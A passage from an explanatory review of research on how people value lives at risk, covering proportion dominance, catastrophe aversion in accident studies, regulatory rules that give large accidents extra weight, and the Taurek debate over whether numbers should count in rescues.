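Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explained their results with prospect theory's value function for losses. If the badness of a death toll is its square root, for example, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the badness from 44.7 to 31.6, an improvement of about 13 units. Cutting deaths from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it from 314.6 to 313.0, an improvement of about 1.6. Saving a thousand lives therefore counts about eight times as much in the smaller disaster. A programme in the larger disaster would have to save about 8,100 people to achieve the same 13-unit improvement.

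The curve relating value to the number of lives saved must bend strongly to fit the results of the grant experiment. The table shows how many people a treatment would have to save from the disease that kills 290,000 to be worth as much as one that saves 9,000 people from a disease that kills 15,000.

| Rule for valuing deaths | Lives required out of 290,000 |
|---|---|
| Every death counts the same | 9,000 |
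| Deaths to the power 0.88 | about 13,400 |
| Square root of deaths | about 46,500 |
| Deaths to the power 0.32 | about 80,300 |
| Same proportion saved | 174,000 |
| Median answer of the 65 percent | 100,000 |

The exponent of 0.88, though enough to reverse choices in the disease problem, produces barely any numbing here. The exponent of 0.32 comes from research by Summers, Slovic and others on how people perceive the death tolls of wars. It implies that a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. This exponent comes much closer to the median answer, but the same research found an exponent of 0.99, nearly a straight line, when people saw the tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war.

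The plane experiment contains a better test of the curve, because it also varied how much aid a camp already had. In some scenarios the plane arrived early, when aid met only 5 percent of the need, and in others it arrived late and brought the total to 95 percent. If the curve flattens as deaths increase, the last lives saved are worth the most, because saving them brings the death toll close to zero. The plane's 1,500 patients and the stated percentages imply about 3,300 patients in a small camp and 75,000 in a large one. With those numbers, arriving late instead of early should raise the average rating about 70 percent as much as serving a small camp instead of a large one, whether the exponent is 0.32, 0.5 or 0.88.

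The actual effect was much smaller. Late planes had an average rating of 5.73 and early planes 5.27, a gap of 0.46 points, compared with 1.92 for camp size. Timing also didn't significantly affect whether students would send the plane. This doesn't rule out the curve, because ratings may not rise evenly with value and small camps were already rated close to the top of the scale. But the result fits better with students who mostly looked at the 45 percent and the 2 percent.

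### A preference for high proportions

On the rival account, people prefer to save a large share of a group, which explains their choices without a curve over the number of deaths. Slovic lists a 1997 paper by Jonathan Baron among the studies that found numbing or proportional reasoning. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, came to the idea by asking why people give so much to rescue one known person. When the toddler Jessica McClure was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987, Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four explanations, including vivid detail about the victim and the certainty of death without a rescue. Only the proportion saved mattered in both experiments. A known victim is a group of one, so the whole group will die if nobody helps.

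One question compared two road-safety programmes that would each save 25 lives a year. The first would prevent all 25 deaths at a particular interchange, and the second would prevent 25 of the country's 50,000 traffic deaths. Among 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 51 percent rated the interchange programme higher and 15 percent rated it lower. Some may have found it more believable that a programme could fix one interchange. To address this, Jenni and Loewenstein asked airport visitors about a single project that would save two pedestrians a year at an intersection in Pittsburgh. They varied only the total that the two deaths were part of, which was 4 at the intersection, 112 in the region or 1,700 in the state. Priority ratings fell as the total grew, though the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.06).

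Some results are hard to explain with any curve that assigns a value to each number of lives saved. Slovic describes a study in which students rated their support for new airport safety equipment. Those who read that it would save 98 percent of 150 lives at risk supported it more than those who read that it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85 percent of 150 lives, about 128, got more support than saving 150. Slovic argues that 150 lives is hard to judge on its own, while 98 percent is obviously close to the best possible result.

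People can also have a good reason to care about proportions. If 25 people in a group of 100 will die, each member faces a one-in-four risk, but if 25 in a group of 50,000 will die, each faces a risk of one in 2,000. Someone who thinks the people in the greatest danger have the strongest claim to help will favour the smaller group. Jenni and Loewenstein are sceptical, because the boundaries of a group can be drawn differently. A population loses the same number of people whether a disease kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of it or everyone is susceptible and a tenth die. They make a partial exception for groups that are meaningful in themselves, such as a family or a small town.

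### Judging the options side by side

If people favour high proportions only because a number of lives is hard to judge on its own, the preference should weaken when they see two programmes together. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on why people feel less good about helping when there are others they cannot help, reports that in the grant experiment the number of lives mattered more than the proportion once people compared the treatments directly.

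But the preference does not always disappear. Jenni and Loewenstein had 41 other people compare the two road programmes directly and let them rate the two as equally important. Again 51 percent favoured the interchange, and only 7 percent favoured the national programme. Bartels and Burnett (2011) describe an experiment in which respondents imagined that terrorists had released anthrax over two cities. They could save 225 of the 300 people expected to die in one city, or 230 of the 920 expected to die in the other. Nearly half chose to save the 225.

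| Options compared directly | Lives given up for the higher proportion | Share preferring the higher proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 of 11,000, or 4,500 of 250,000 | 0 | 44% |
| 25 of 25, or 25 of 50,000 | 0 | 51% |
| 225 of 300, or 230 of 920 | 5 | nearly half |
| 10,000 of 15,000, or 20,000 of 290,000 | 10,000 | 25% |

The last row counts everyone who ranked the smallest disease first, including those who did not rank the other two by proportion. The studies differ in their respondents and questions, so the table gives only a rough picture. Many people seem to use proportion as a tie-breaker, or to accept slightly fewer lives saved for a higher proportion, but most won't save half as many people for it.

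The anthrax problem comes from Bartels (2006), *Proportion Dominance*, whose title is the usual name for choosing to save a larger share of a group even when this saves fewer lives. When respondents considered the principle, most agreed that one should not do this. People who scored as "rational" thinkers on a questionnaire did it less often than those who scored as "experiential" thinkers, who rely more on intuition. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* reports a similar link using a range of measures, including response times and tests of numeracy and reflection. People who preferred saving 10 of 10 to saving 11 of 100 tended to deliberate less. The link was absent when choosing the higher proportion did not mean saving fewer lives, so favouring the interchange over the national programme may be a considered view even if saving the 225 is a slip.

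Slovic describes a similar reversal in donations. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to donate toward treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same in both cases, but people gave more for the single child. When other participants had to choose between one of the children and the remaining seven, 69 percent chose the seven.

### What shape is the value of lives?

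Slovic uses results like these to compare several possible curves for the value of saving lives. Counting every life equally gives a straight line. He also sees a case for a curve that steepens as losses grow, because very large losses can threaten the survival of a whole community. But he thinks people's feelings follow a curve that flattens, so that they hardly notice the difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88.

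Slovic thinks even the flattening curve is too generous a description of how people respond to genocide, because it implies that concern starts strong and never falls as the death toll rises. He proposes that compassion can collapse as numbers grow, as the donations for one child and for eight suggest. If the collapse described how people value lives, saving eight children would be worth less than saving one of them. The 69 percent who chose the seven children evidently didn't believe that, so the collapse probably describes how people feel when they consider one appeal at a time.

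Olivola and Sagara's 2009 research offers an explanation for why the response to rising death tolls flattens. Christopher Olivola argues in the British Academy Review (2010) that people have no built-in scale for death tolls. They compare each toll with others they remember from the news or from conversation, and its impact depends on how many of those it exceeds. Suppose someone remembers ten events that killed 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15, 40, 300 and 20,000 people. A toll of 10 exceeds five of them, and a toll of 20 exceeds seven. Tolls of 1,000 and 1,010 both exceed nine, so the ten extra deaths add no impact. Most deadly events kill few people, so most people remember mainly small tolls, and the impact of a toll rises steeply at first and then levels off.

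This theory predicts that people who often hear about large disasters will be better at telling large death tolls apart. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Sensitivity fell off faster as tolls rose in Japan and the United States, which had experienced fewer large disasters. The countries also differ in many other ways, so the researchers' experiment, which showed people different sets of death tolls before the disease problem, is stronger evidence.

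The theory also explains why that experiment could change people's choices. In the loss frame, the woman with the ten memories compares tolls of 400 and 600 deaths, which both exceed nine of the tolls she remembers. The sure option has a badness of 0.9 and the gamble two-thirds of that, or 0.6, so she gambles. Another person might remember three tolls below 400, six between 400 and 600, and one above 600. For him, the sure option has a badness of 0.3 and the gamble is still 0.6, so he takes the sure option. The theory can explain both choices without assuming that either person has a settled attitude to risk.

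### What proportions mean for choices under risk

Someone who values lives strictly by proportion is risk neutral in the disease problem. Saving 200 of 600 people is worth one third, and so is a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Describing the options in terms of deaths gives the same result, so proportional valuation produces no framing effect. Proportional valuation does affect risky choices when the options concern different groups.

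Suppose someone who values lives by the proportion saved must choose between saving 20 people for certain in a village of 100 and a one-in-ten chance of saving 200 people in a city of 10,000. Both options save 20 people on average, but that is 20 percent of the village and only 0.2 percent of the city, so she takes the sure option. Now suppose the sure option saves 20 people in the city, and the gamble is a one-in-five chance of saving the whole village. Both options again save 20 people on average, but this time she gambles. An experimenter who looked only at the number of survivors would call her risk averse in the first choice and risk seeking in the second, but she chose the village both times because it offered the higher average proportion saved.

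Proportions may also affect risk-taking if people attach special value to saving everyone. In one experiment in *Compassion Fade*, respondents chose between two options that would each kill 75 people on average, one of which offered a chance of no deaths but a high risk of 150. Choices split about evenly, and many people said the chance of no deaths attracted them. When the good outcome included one identified victim, only 34 percent chose the risky option, although its average toll had risen by just half a death. Details about the victim may partly explain the drop. But if people give extra weight to a complete rescue, they should gamble more in both frames of the disease problem, since the gamble might save all 600 in each.

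The curve explains both numbing and the framing effect only if people count from a different starting point in each case. Under prospect theory, people in the gain frame start from everyone dying and count the lives saved. If they did the same in the refugee experiments, 4,500 survivors would be worth the same in either camp. To show numbing, they must start from nobody dying and count the deaths that remain, even though the descriptions mention lives saved. People could do both if the starting point depends on what a description emphasises. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found more numbing when the question stressed the size of the tragedy than when it stressed what each treatment would achieve.

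In the plane experiment, some planes were certain to work and others had only a 60 percent chance of working. Students gave the certain planes an average rating of 5.67 and the unreliable ones 5.33. If they had multiplied the value of a working plane by its chance of working, the unreliable planes would have averaged about 3.4, however they valued the lives saved. People rating one scenario at a time seem to take as little notice of a 40 percent chance of failure as of the number of survivors. The side-by-side choices are therefore a better guide to what the same people would do with two programmes and one budget.

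## Do people want to avoid many deaths at once?

When experimenters have asked people directly, most respondents have not wanted extra weight given to accidents that kill many people at once. Regulators have often assumed that 100 deaths in one accident trouble people more than 100 deaths in separate accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seems to accept a larger toll from many small accidents than from rare severe ones, and many government agencies now give large accidents extra weight in their risk assessments. The flattening curve behind psychophysical numbing implies the opposite, that 100 deaths in one accident should trouble people less.

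### When is one risk more catastrophic than another?

Rheinberger and Treich call a risk more catastrophic when its deaths are more clustered, whatever their cause. They give the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together so that one crash cannot kill both.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate planes | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Same plane | 99% | 0% | 1% |

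The expected number of deaths is 0.02 in both rows. Sharing a plane makes it a hundred times as likely that both leaders die, but it also makes it slightly more likely that both survive.

The second row is a mean-preserving spread of the first, meaning that its outcomes are further apart but the average number of deaths is the same. It splits the first row's 1.98 percent chance that one leader dies equally between the outcome in which nobody dies and the outcome in which both do. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk when expected deaths are equal, catastrophe acceptance is the reverse preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between the two.

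The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in 1968 in which bunching deaths seems better. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has an unidentified defect. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however the family divides itself among the planes. If they fly together, it is very unlikely that some of them will survive to mourn the others. A person could therefore consistently want the President and Vice President to fly apart and the family to fly together.

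The formal definition compares two risks with the same expected number of deaths. One is more catastrophic than the other if its average badness is at least as high under every function that assigns a badness to each number of deaths and makes each further death worse than the last. A more catastrophic risk always has a larger variance, but a larger variance alone does not make a risk more catastrophic.

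Catastrophe aversion also depends on more than the worst case. For example, one factory might have a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a 10 percent chance of one that kills 10. Another might have the same 1 percent chance of killing 100, but a 5 percent chance of a smaller accident that kills 20. Both have two expected deaths and the same worst case, yet a catastrophe-averse person prefers the first.

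Researchers often summarize this attitude with one number, γ (gamma). They assume that an accident with d deaths has a badness of d^γ and estimate γ from people's choices. A γ above 1 means catastrophe aversion, and a γ below 1 means catastrophe acceptance. The table shows how many separate single-death accidents would be as bad as one larger accident.

| Deaths in one accident | γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
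|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 48 | 100 | 251 |
| 1,000 | 331 | 1,000 | 3,981 |

Someone with an exponent of 0.84 would prefer a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths to one certain death, because the chance has a badness of 0.48 and the certain death has a badness of 1. With an exponent of 1.2, the chance has a badness of 2.5, so she would choose the certain death.

The exponent of 0.84 comes from *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger 2010), in which people chose between road-safety options that differed in the number of accidents and the number of deaths. The options involved only one to six deaths a year. Within that range the exponent makes little difference, so the figure of 48 for a 100-death accident extrapolates well beyond the choices people made.

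### Which accidents would people prevent first?

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) challenged the common view that one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total toll. That view amounts to an exponent above 1. As Rheinberger and Treich describe the study, several hundred students chose whether to reduce the frequency of single-death accidents or of accidents that kill 300 people. More than 70 percent chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10 percent.

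The London Underground is a harder test, because people supposedly dread a crash or fire in a tunnel. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were. When the same people had to allocate a safety budget, 23 percent preferred to spend it on reducing large accidents.

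Unlike choices between gambles, their first question includes no odds, so distorted probabilities cannot explain the answers. The same number of people die in either case, so people who thought the separate accidents worse either gave the deaths in a single accident less weight or objected to something else about having many accidents.

In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues (2012), members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents over rare large ones. Public administrators had no clear preference, with roughly 40 percent on each side and 20 percent indifferent. Rheinberger found no such difference, as neither lay people nor hazard experts were risk averse in his two tasks, which covered accidents with up to 100 deaths. In the task that used the gamble-tradeoff method, most respondents' exponents were also below 1.

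In Fischhoff's 1983 study, large majorities chose the gamble in every version, with tolls from 100 to 100,000 deaths. Choosing the gamble over the sure option counts as catastrophe acceptance, because the gamble has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread of possible tolls. But Fischhoff described the outcomes only as deaths, which he considered the natural way to describe them, so the framing effect accounts for some of the acceptance in studies like his. When both survivors and deaths were stated, most of Gaines's respondents took the sure option, which makes them catastrophe averse by the same definition.

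Rheinberger and Treich's table lists 19 studies, of which they classify 13 as evidence of catastrophe acceptance, three as evidence of aversion and three as mixed. This count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is, because the 13 include the refugee-camp and grant experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, which varied how many people were at risk, not how concentrated the deaths were. The accident studies are more relevant, and in them members of the public fairly consistently prefer to prevent small accidents.

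### When people do want to avoid the large accident

The strongest aversion in the review comes from 22 senior French administrators. Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked them what probability would make an accident that kills 100 people as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 10, and asked the same about an accident that kills 1,000. A catastrophe-neutral person would say one in 100 and one in 1,000, which keep the expected deaths at one. With an exponent of 1.2 on the number of deaths, the larger accidents would have to be rarer to be equally bad, at about one in 160 and one in 2,500.

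The administrators' answers implied strong aversion, but there were only 22 of them, and they were responsible for local safety. An official who expects an inquiry after a disaster may want to avoid disasters for reasons unrelated to how bad the deaths are. Their answers are better evidence of how such officials manage risks than of what the public values.

Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found an aversion to many deaths at once in choices about the risks of generating electricity. Their respondents chose between options that differed in several ways, including the probability of a nuclear accident and the number of people it would kill, which ranged from 4,000 to 20,000. Their choices depended on the number of deaths but not on the probability. This would favour policies against large accidents, but it may not reflect a considered view that the 20,000th death is worse than the first. Respondents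 who ignore the difference between two tiny probabilities, because both seem close to zero, will also want to avoid the accident that kills more people.

*Equity and Public Risk* (1982) is the third piece of evidence for aversion to many deaths at once. Most people in the study chose one certain death in a group over a small independent risk for each member, but a replication by Keller and Sarin did not confirm this.

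More recent evidence for aversion concerns illness. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) asked university students to judge risks to other people's health as impartial spectators, and found that they were risk averse towards losses of health across a group. In effect, the students chose whether two misfortunes should occur together in one outcome or separately in different ones. The result may not extend to deaths or to the general public, but it is a reason not to assume that people accept every kind of harm being bunched together.

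### What happens after people experience a disaster?

All of these respondents read about accidents, but people also learn about risk by living through it, and experiencing a large disaster may affect them more than reading its probability. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose where to live in a computer-simulated world. Each student made 400 choices among the houses of three villages and earned points for every round without a disaster.

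One village was safe. In another, disaster struck in one round out of 100 and hit 90 percent of the houses. In the third, it struck in one round out of 10 and hit 9 percent. A house in either risky village therefore had a 0.9 percent chance of damage in each round, and damage took away the same number of points in both. The table gives the share of choices for each village, first when all three yielded almost the same number of points on average and then when the damage from disasters was greater.

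| Village | Equal average pay | Greater damage |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41% | 52% |
| Rare, large disasters | 30% | 23% |
| Frequent, small disasters | 29% | 25% |

Overall, the students showed almost no preference between the two risky villages. But they were more likely to leave the area in the round after a large disaster than after a small one. Near-misses had little effect, which suggests that losing their own house affected students much more than watching a neighbour's burn down. Some students kept returning to the risky villages despite the disasters they had seen.

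The experiments provide little evidence about how a planner should weigh deaths, because the students lost points in a game, for an average bonus of about $2.50, and were protecting only themselves. But the results suggest that a survey taken just after a disaster could find much more aversion than one taken in a year without a disaster. Two other observations are consistent with this. In the year after the September 11 attacks, Americans who switched from planes to cars suffered substantially more deaths on the road than they would have in the air, according to a study that Liang and colleagues cite. Chinese residents near a nuclear plant judged the risk of an accident higher and less acceptable after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

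Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, tested whether people mind a risk less when everyone else faces the same outcome. They gave 91 participants in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5 percent chance of losing it. In one condition, a separate random draw decided whether each person lost the money, and in the other, a single draw decided for the whole group. Participants would pay an average of €2.21 to remove the individual risk and €1.92 to remove the shared one, though each person's chance of losing was the same.

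The 29-cent gap is statistically significant, but the paper reports 99 degrees of freedom for the test, while 91 people would give 90, so the calculation needs checking. An earlier study by Friedl and colleagues (2014) found the same tendency, with people willing to pay more to insure against losses that hit them independently than against losses that hit everyone together. Both results may reflect envy or embarrassment. Someone who loses €20 alone can compare herself with others who kept theirs, but a planner's choice about strangers' deaths has no clear equivalent of this comparison.

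Manghi and Di Cagno also asked participants how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would pay to remove the risk of nuclear war or of a fatal illness. On average, they would pay about €41,700 for war and €54,500 for illness. The two threats differ in probability and many other ways, so the gap does not show that people give less weight to a danger because others share it.

### Dread, blame and remembered disasters

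Dread is the usual explanation for the exceptions. People fear hazards they cannot control more than familiar ones. Rheinberger and Treich use this to explain why Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to nuclear accidents, while Rheinberger found acceptance of road accidents. But the nuclear accidents killed thousands of people and the road accidents at most a handful, so the number of deaths could explain the difference just as well.

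The London results better separate concern about large accidents from concern about lack of control. Jones-Lee and Loomes found that people valued safety on the Underground much more highly than on the roads. The researchers attributed the whole difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and none of it to the possibility of a large accident. Passengers can want to spend more on preventing each death in a hazard they can't control without thinking that deaths are worse when they happen together.

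Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, makes a related distinction between disliking large numbers of deaths and disliking a fate that one event decides for everybody. She compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

- Everyone has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of dying, as people with high cholesterol might.
- There is a one-in-ten chance of a chemical or radioactive release that exposes everyone to a one-in-100 chance of dying.
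- There is a one-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills all 1,000.

The deaths become more bunched from each risk to the next, but individuals also have less control. With high cholesterol, each person's fate is separate and partly under his own control. A respondent who would rather prevent the release than the heart disease may be objecting to the lack of control. Linnerooth-Buyer finds that objection easier to defend than valuing lives more because they end together, although economists have usually treated the objection as less rational.

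Blame may explain why the public leans the other way. Rheinberger's respondents said that the authorities should answer for many small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random. On this view, 25 separate deaths on the Underground suggest 25 failures by its managers, while a single accident with 25 deaths suggests one. In two surveys reported in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010), respondents put a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system than on preventing deaths caused by the victim's own irresponsible behaviour. However, Rheinberger's respondents explained their choices only after making them, so they may have been justifying preferences that they held for other reasons.

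People may also read an accident as a warning about the future. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that, because accidents are such signals, no function of the number of deaths can capture their effect on society. If a hundred similar accidents suggest a fault that will cause more, while one large accident looks like a freak event, people may choose to fix the fault first. With a new technology, a single accident could be the more worrying signal. This could explain why people answer differently about nuclear power and roads, but it would also mean that an exponent estimated from one hazard is a poor guide to another.

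Olivola's account of remembered death tolls predicts acceptance without reference to blame. Of the ten events that the woman in the earlier example remembers, eight killed fewer than 100 people and five killed fewer than 10. For her, an accident that kills 100 has an impact of 0.8. One that kills 10 has an impact of 0.5, so ten such accidents have a total impact of 5. She would much rather prevent the ten small accidents, though either choice saves 100 lives. The account gives a reason for the public's preference, but it does not explain why people would react differently to nuclear and road accidents with the same toll. It could do so only if people compared each accident only with others of its kind.

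### How much depends on the question

The format of a question can create a preference for preventing small accidents. Suppose one programme prevents a death that is otherwise certain, and another removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill 100 people. Both save one life on average, but the first is certain to save one life, while the second has a 1 percent chance of saving 100. A person who is risk averse about lives saved chooses the first, which leaves the risk of the large accident in place. The experimenter would classify her as accepting of catastrophes, although she chose the first programme out of caution.

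If people think about the deaths that remain, choosing the programme that prevents one certain death means accepting a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths. Someone who is risk seeking about deaths will make that choice. Prospect theory's value function therefore predicts a preference for preventing the small accident whether people think about lives saved or deaths remaining, which may be why the result recurs in questions about safety budgets.

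Probability weighting should have the opposite effect, because people who overweight small chances should worry more about rare disasters. With the 1992 estimates from money gambles, a 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.04, and 100 deaths are about 58 times as bad as one. A 1 percent chance of 100 deaths would then be about 2.3 times as bad as one certain death. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that probability weighting either does not apply to choices about lives or is outweighed by stronger influences.

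A third possibility is that people neglect some of the numbers. In the road-safety choices, respondents put more weight on the frequency of accidents than on the deaths in each. In the nuclear choices, they focused on the deaths and neglected the probability. People who focused on whichever number was easier to compare could produce both results without having any stable attitude to many deaths at once. An exponent fitted to their choices would still be above or below 1.

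### Rules that give large accidents extra weight

Standard cost-benefit analysis is catastrophe neutral. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, an amount per death prevented that is inferred from what people are willing to pay for small reductions in risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote their review. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths is worth $8 million, the same as preventing one certain death.

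In 1998 Bohnenblust and Slovic proposed accounting for attitudes to catastrophe by multiplying the same dollar value by the number of deaths raised to a power. With an exponent of 1.2, removing the 1 percent chance would be worth about $20 million, and with 0.84 about $3.8 million. The choice of exponent changes the justified spending about fivefold, and studies disagree about whether the exponent is above or below 1.

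Some European countries limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Regulators plot the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and draw a line that the curve must not cross. If the line has a slope of 1 (on logarithmic scales), an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A steeper line is catastrophe averse, so with a slope of 2, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare.

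Suppose a rule with a slope of 2 allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 10,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in a million years. At one plant, the only possible accident kills 10 people and happens slightly less often than once in 10,000 years. At another, the only possible accident kills 100 people and happens once in 500,000 years. The first plant passes and the second fails, even though the second has less than a quarter as many expected deaths (0.0002 a year, compared with about 0.0009).

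The rule also in effect judges each plant only at the point on its curve where accident frequency is highest relative to the limit, as Evans and Verlander (1997) showed. A plant that fails because of its 100-death accidents would still fail if it halved the number of smaller accidents, however many lives that saved. Rheinberger and Treich mainly object that such limits lack a good theoretical foundation.

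Another rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths and compares the total with a limit. With a multiple of 3, the totals for Linnerooth-Buyer's three risks are about 4 for the independent risks, 10.5 for the release and 96 for the event that kills everyone. Each risk has one expected death, so nearly all of the difference comes from the penalty for deaths occurring together.

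Agencies have justified giving extra weight to large accidents by saying that the public is averse to them. Rheinberger's results, the Underground survey and the Swedish survey give that justification little support for accidents with up to a few hundred deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer also quotes an argument against the extra weight from Lichtenstein and colleagues, that social decision makers have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. Money for preventing a rare disaster may save more people if an agency spends it on smoking or heart disease. She does not think this settles the matter, because people may reasonably care about how they die and who controls the risk, as well as their chance of survival.

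The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for giving extra weight to many deaths at once, without relying on what the public prefers. In 2007 he compared a certain loss of 200 lives, an even chance of losing 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, all of which have 200 expected deaths. The table shows how bad each would be, relative to the certain loss, under three exponents.

| Risk | γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
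|---|---|---|---|
| 200 certain deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even chance of 400 deaths | 0.90 | 1 | 1.15 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 0.11 | 1 | 15.8 |

Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million people first. That was about two-thirds of the US population, and he argues that losing them would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. He also worried that in practice people might give this threat the lowest priority, because they often neglect very unlikely dangers.

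An extreme disaster could destroy the institutions that help survivors recover. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of a large asteroid strike, after which the courts would probably not work. Someone who counts every death equally can accept this argument, since the collapse would cause deaths and suffering beyond the initial toll. But it is not a reason to treat 30 deaths in one train crash as worse than 30 deaths in separate accidents, because society keeps working after either.

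Most of the experiments put fewer than 1,000 lives at risk, so they do not test Sunstein's view. A single exponent would also describe his view badly, because he could be neutral between 200 certain deaths and a 50% chance of 400 deaths, and still give enormous extra weight to the loss of most of a country. A curve that stays straight up to some very large death toll and then steepens would fit his view, but a regulator could not find where it steepens by asking people about road accidents.

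Sunstein argued in 2005 that rich countries spend too much on preventing rare disasters, because the public overestimates the probability of events it dreads and politicians respond to its fears. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can correct an exaggerated probability and then give extra weight to the deaths if the accident would threaten society as a whole. The correction would usually lower the priority of preventing a feared accident with a few dozen victims.

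## Do people prefer equal chances or the most survivors?

Limits on large accidents depend on how many people might die together. Two plants can meet the same limit even though one puts all its danger on a few neighbours and the other spreads it over a city. Many people would call the first less fair. Fairness is also a concern in rescues, where giving everybody an equal chance can mean fewer people survive.

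In the standard example, six people will die without a scarce drug. David needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. The philosopher Philippa Foot described the case, and Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, used it to argue that nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them. Philosophers have defended three ways of deciding whom to save.

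| Rule | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The weighted lottery saves the five with a probability of 5/6 and David otherwise, for an average of 4.33 survivors (5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1). Choosing the coin is not risk seeking as defined for the disease problem, because the options differ in their expected number of survivors. Someone who tosses the coin gives up two expected survivors so that all six people have the same chance of being saved.

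### The case for the coin

Taurek thinks, and expects many readers to agree, that it would not be wrong to give David the drug if David were his friend and the five were strangers. But he argues that if five deaths are so much worse than one that there is a duty to prevent them, liking David should not cancel that duty, just as it would not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to the five. He concludes that either it is wrong to save the friend or there was never a duty to save the five.

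He then supposes that the drug belongs to David. David wrongs nobody by taking it, and if someone tells him that five deaths would be worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six would lose his own life by dying, but nobody would lose five lives. Taurek argues that if David may save himself, someone who cares about David may save him too. Someone who cares equally about all six can show it by giving each of them an even chance. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, reads Taurek as holding that only flipping a coin treats each person with appropriate respect. Others think Taurek was only describing what he would do himself.

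Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that this argument also needs the premise that a bystander ought to do whatever the person affected ought to do. In his example, a man could save either his own arm or a stranger's life. If he may save his arm, the premise implies that a bystander may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die. But the man would lose his arm by saving the stranger, while the bystander would lose nothing. People can therefore accept that David may refuse to die for five strangers and still think that a bystander should save the five.

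Sanders considers a choice between saving one astronaut and saving ten billion other people. Taurek's view implies that everyone should still get an even chance. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to accept that numbers matter at some point, but that doesn't show that we should save five people over one because there are more of them.

Taurek's argument also fits a public official less well than a private owner. He accepts that an army doctor with the last of the army's supply would have to give it to five soldiers, even if she would rather save a foreign friend. An official in an outbreak holds public supplies in the same way. But if all six patients are citizens, the official has the same duty to David as to each of the others, and still has to decide whether to toss the coin.

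### The case for numbers and the weighted lottery

Suppose that only David and one stranger need the drug, and a coin toss decides who gets it. Four more strangers then turn out to need it, and the same supply could save either David or all five strangers. Taurek would still toss the coin. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, describes Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon's objection that if each of the four matters, their arrival should make some difference to what the rescuer does.

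Some philosophers argue for saving the five without adding lives together. They say one stranger's claim balances David's, which leaves four claims unopposed. Someone who favors tossing a coin can reply that a toss is the fair response to two equally strong claims, and that David's claim doesn't disappear because someone else has one just like it.

Another argument for saving the five is that all six would have had reason to agree to it before they knew who would need the whole supply. Each would have had a 50 percent chance of surviving under the coin, 72 percent under the weighted lottery and 83 percent under the rule of saving the five. This argument is strongest for rules that a health service adopts before anyone falls ill. It is weaker in an emergency, when David already knows that he is the one who will die.

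The weighted lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and always saving the larger group. Adams notes that always saving the larger group has the same fault that Kamm and Scanlon find in tossing a coin. If a rescuer is going to save three people instead of one, adding a second person to the smaller group changes nothing. In a weighted lottery, that person raises the smaller group's chance from 1/4 to 2/5. The main drawback is that David wins one time in six, and the rescuer then has to let five people die to save him.

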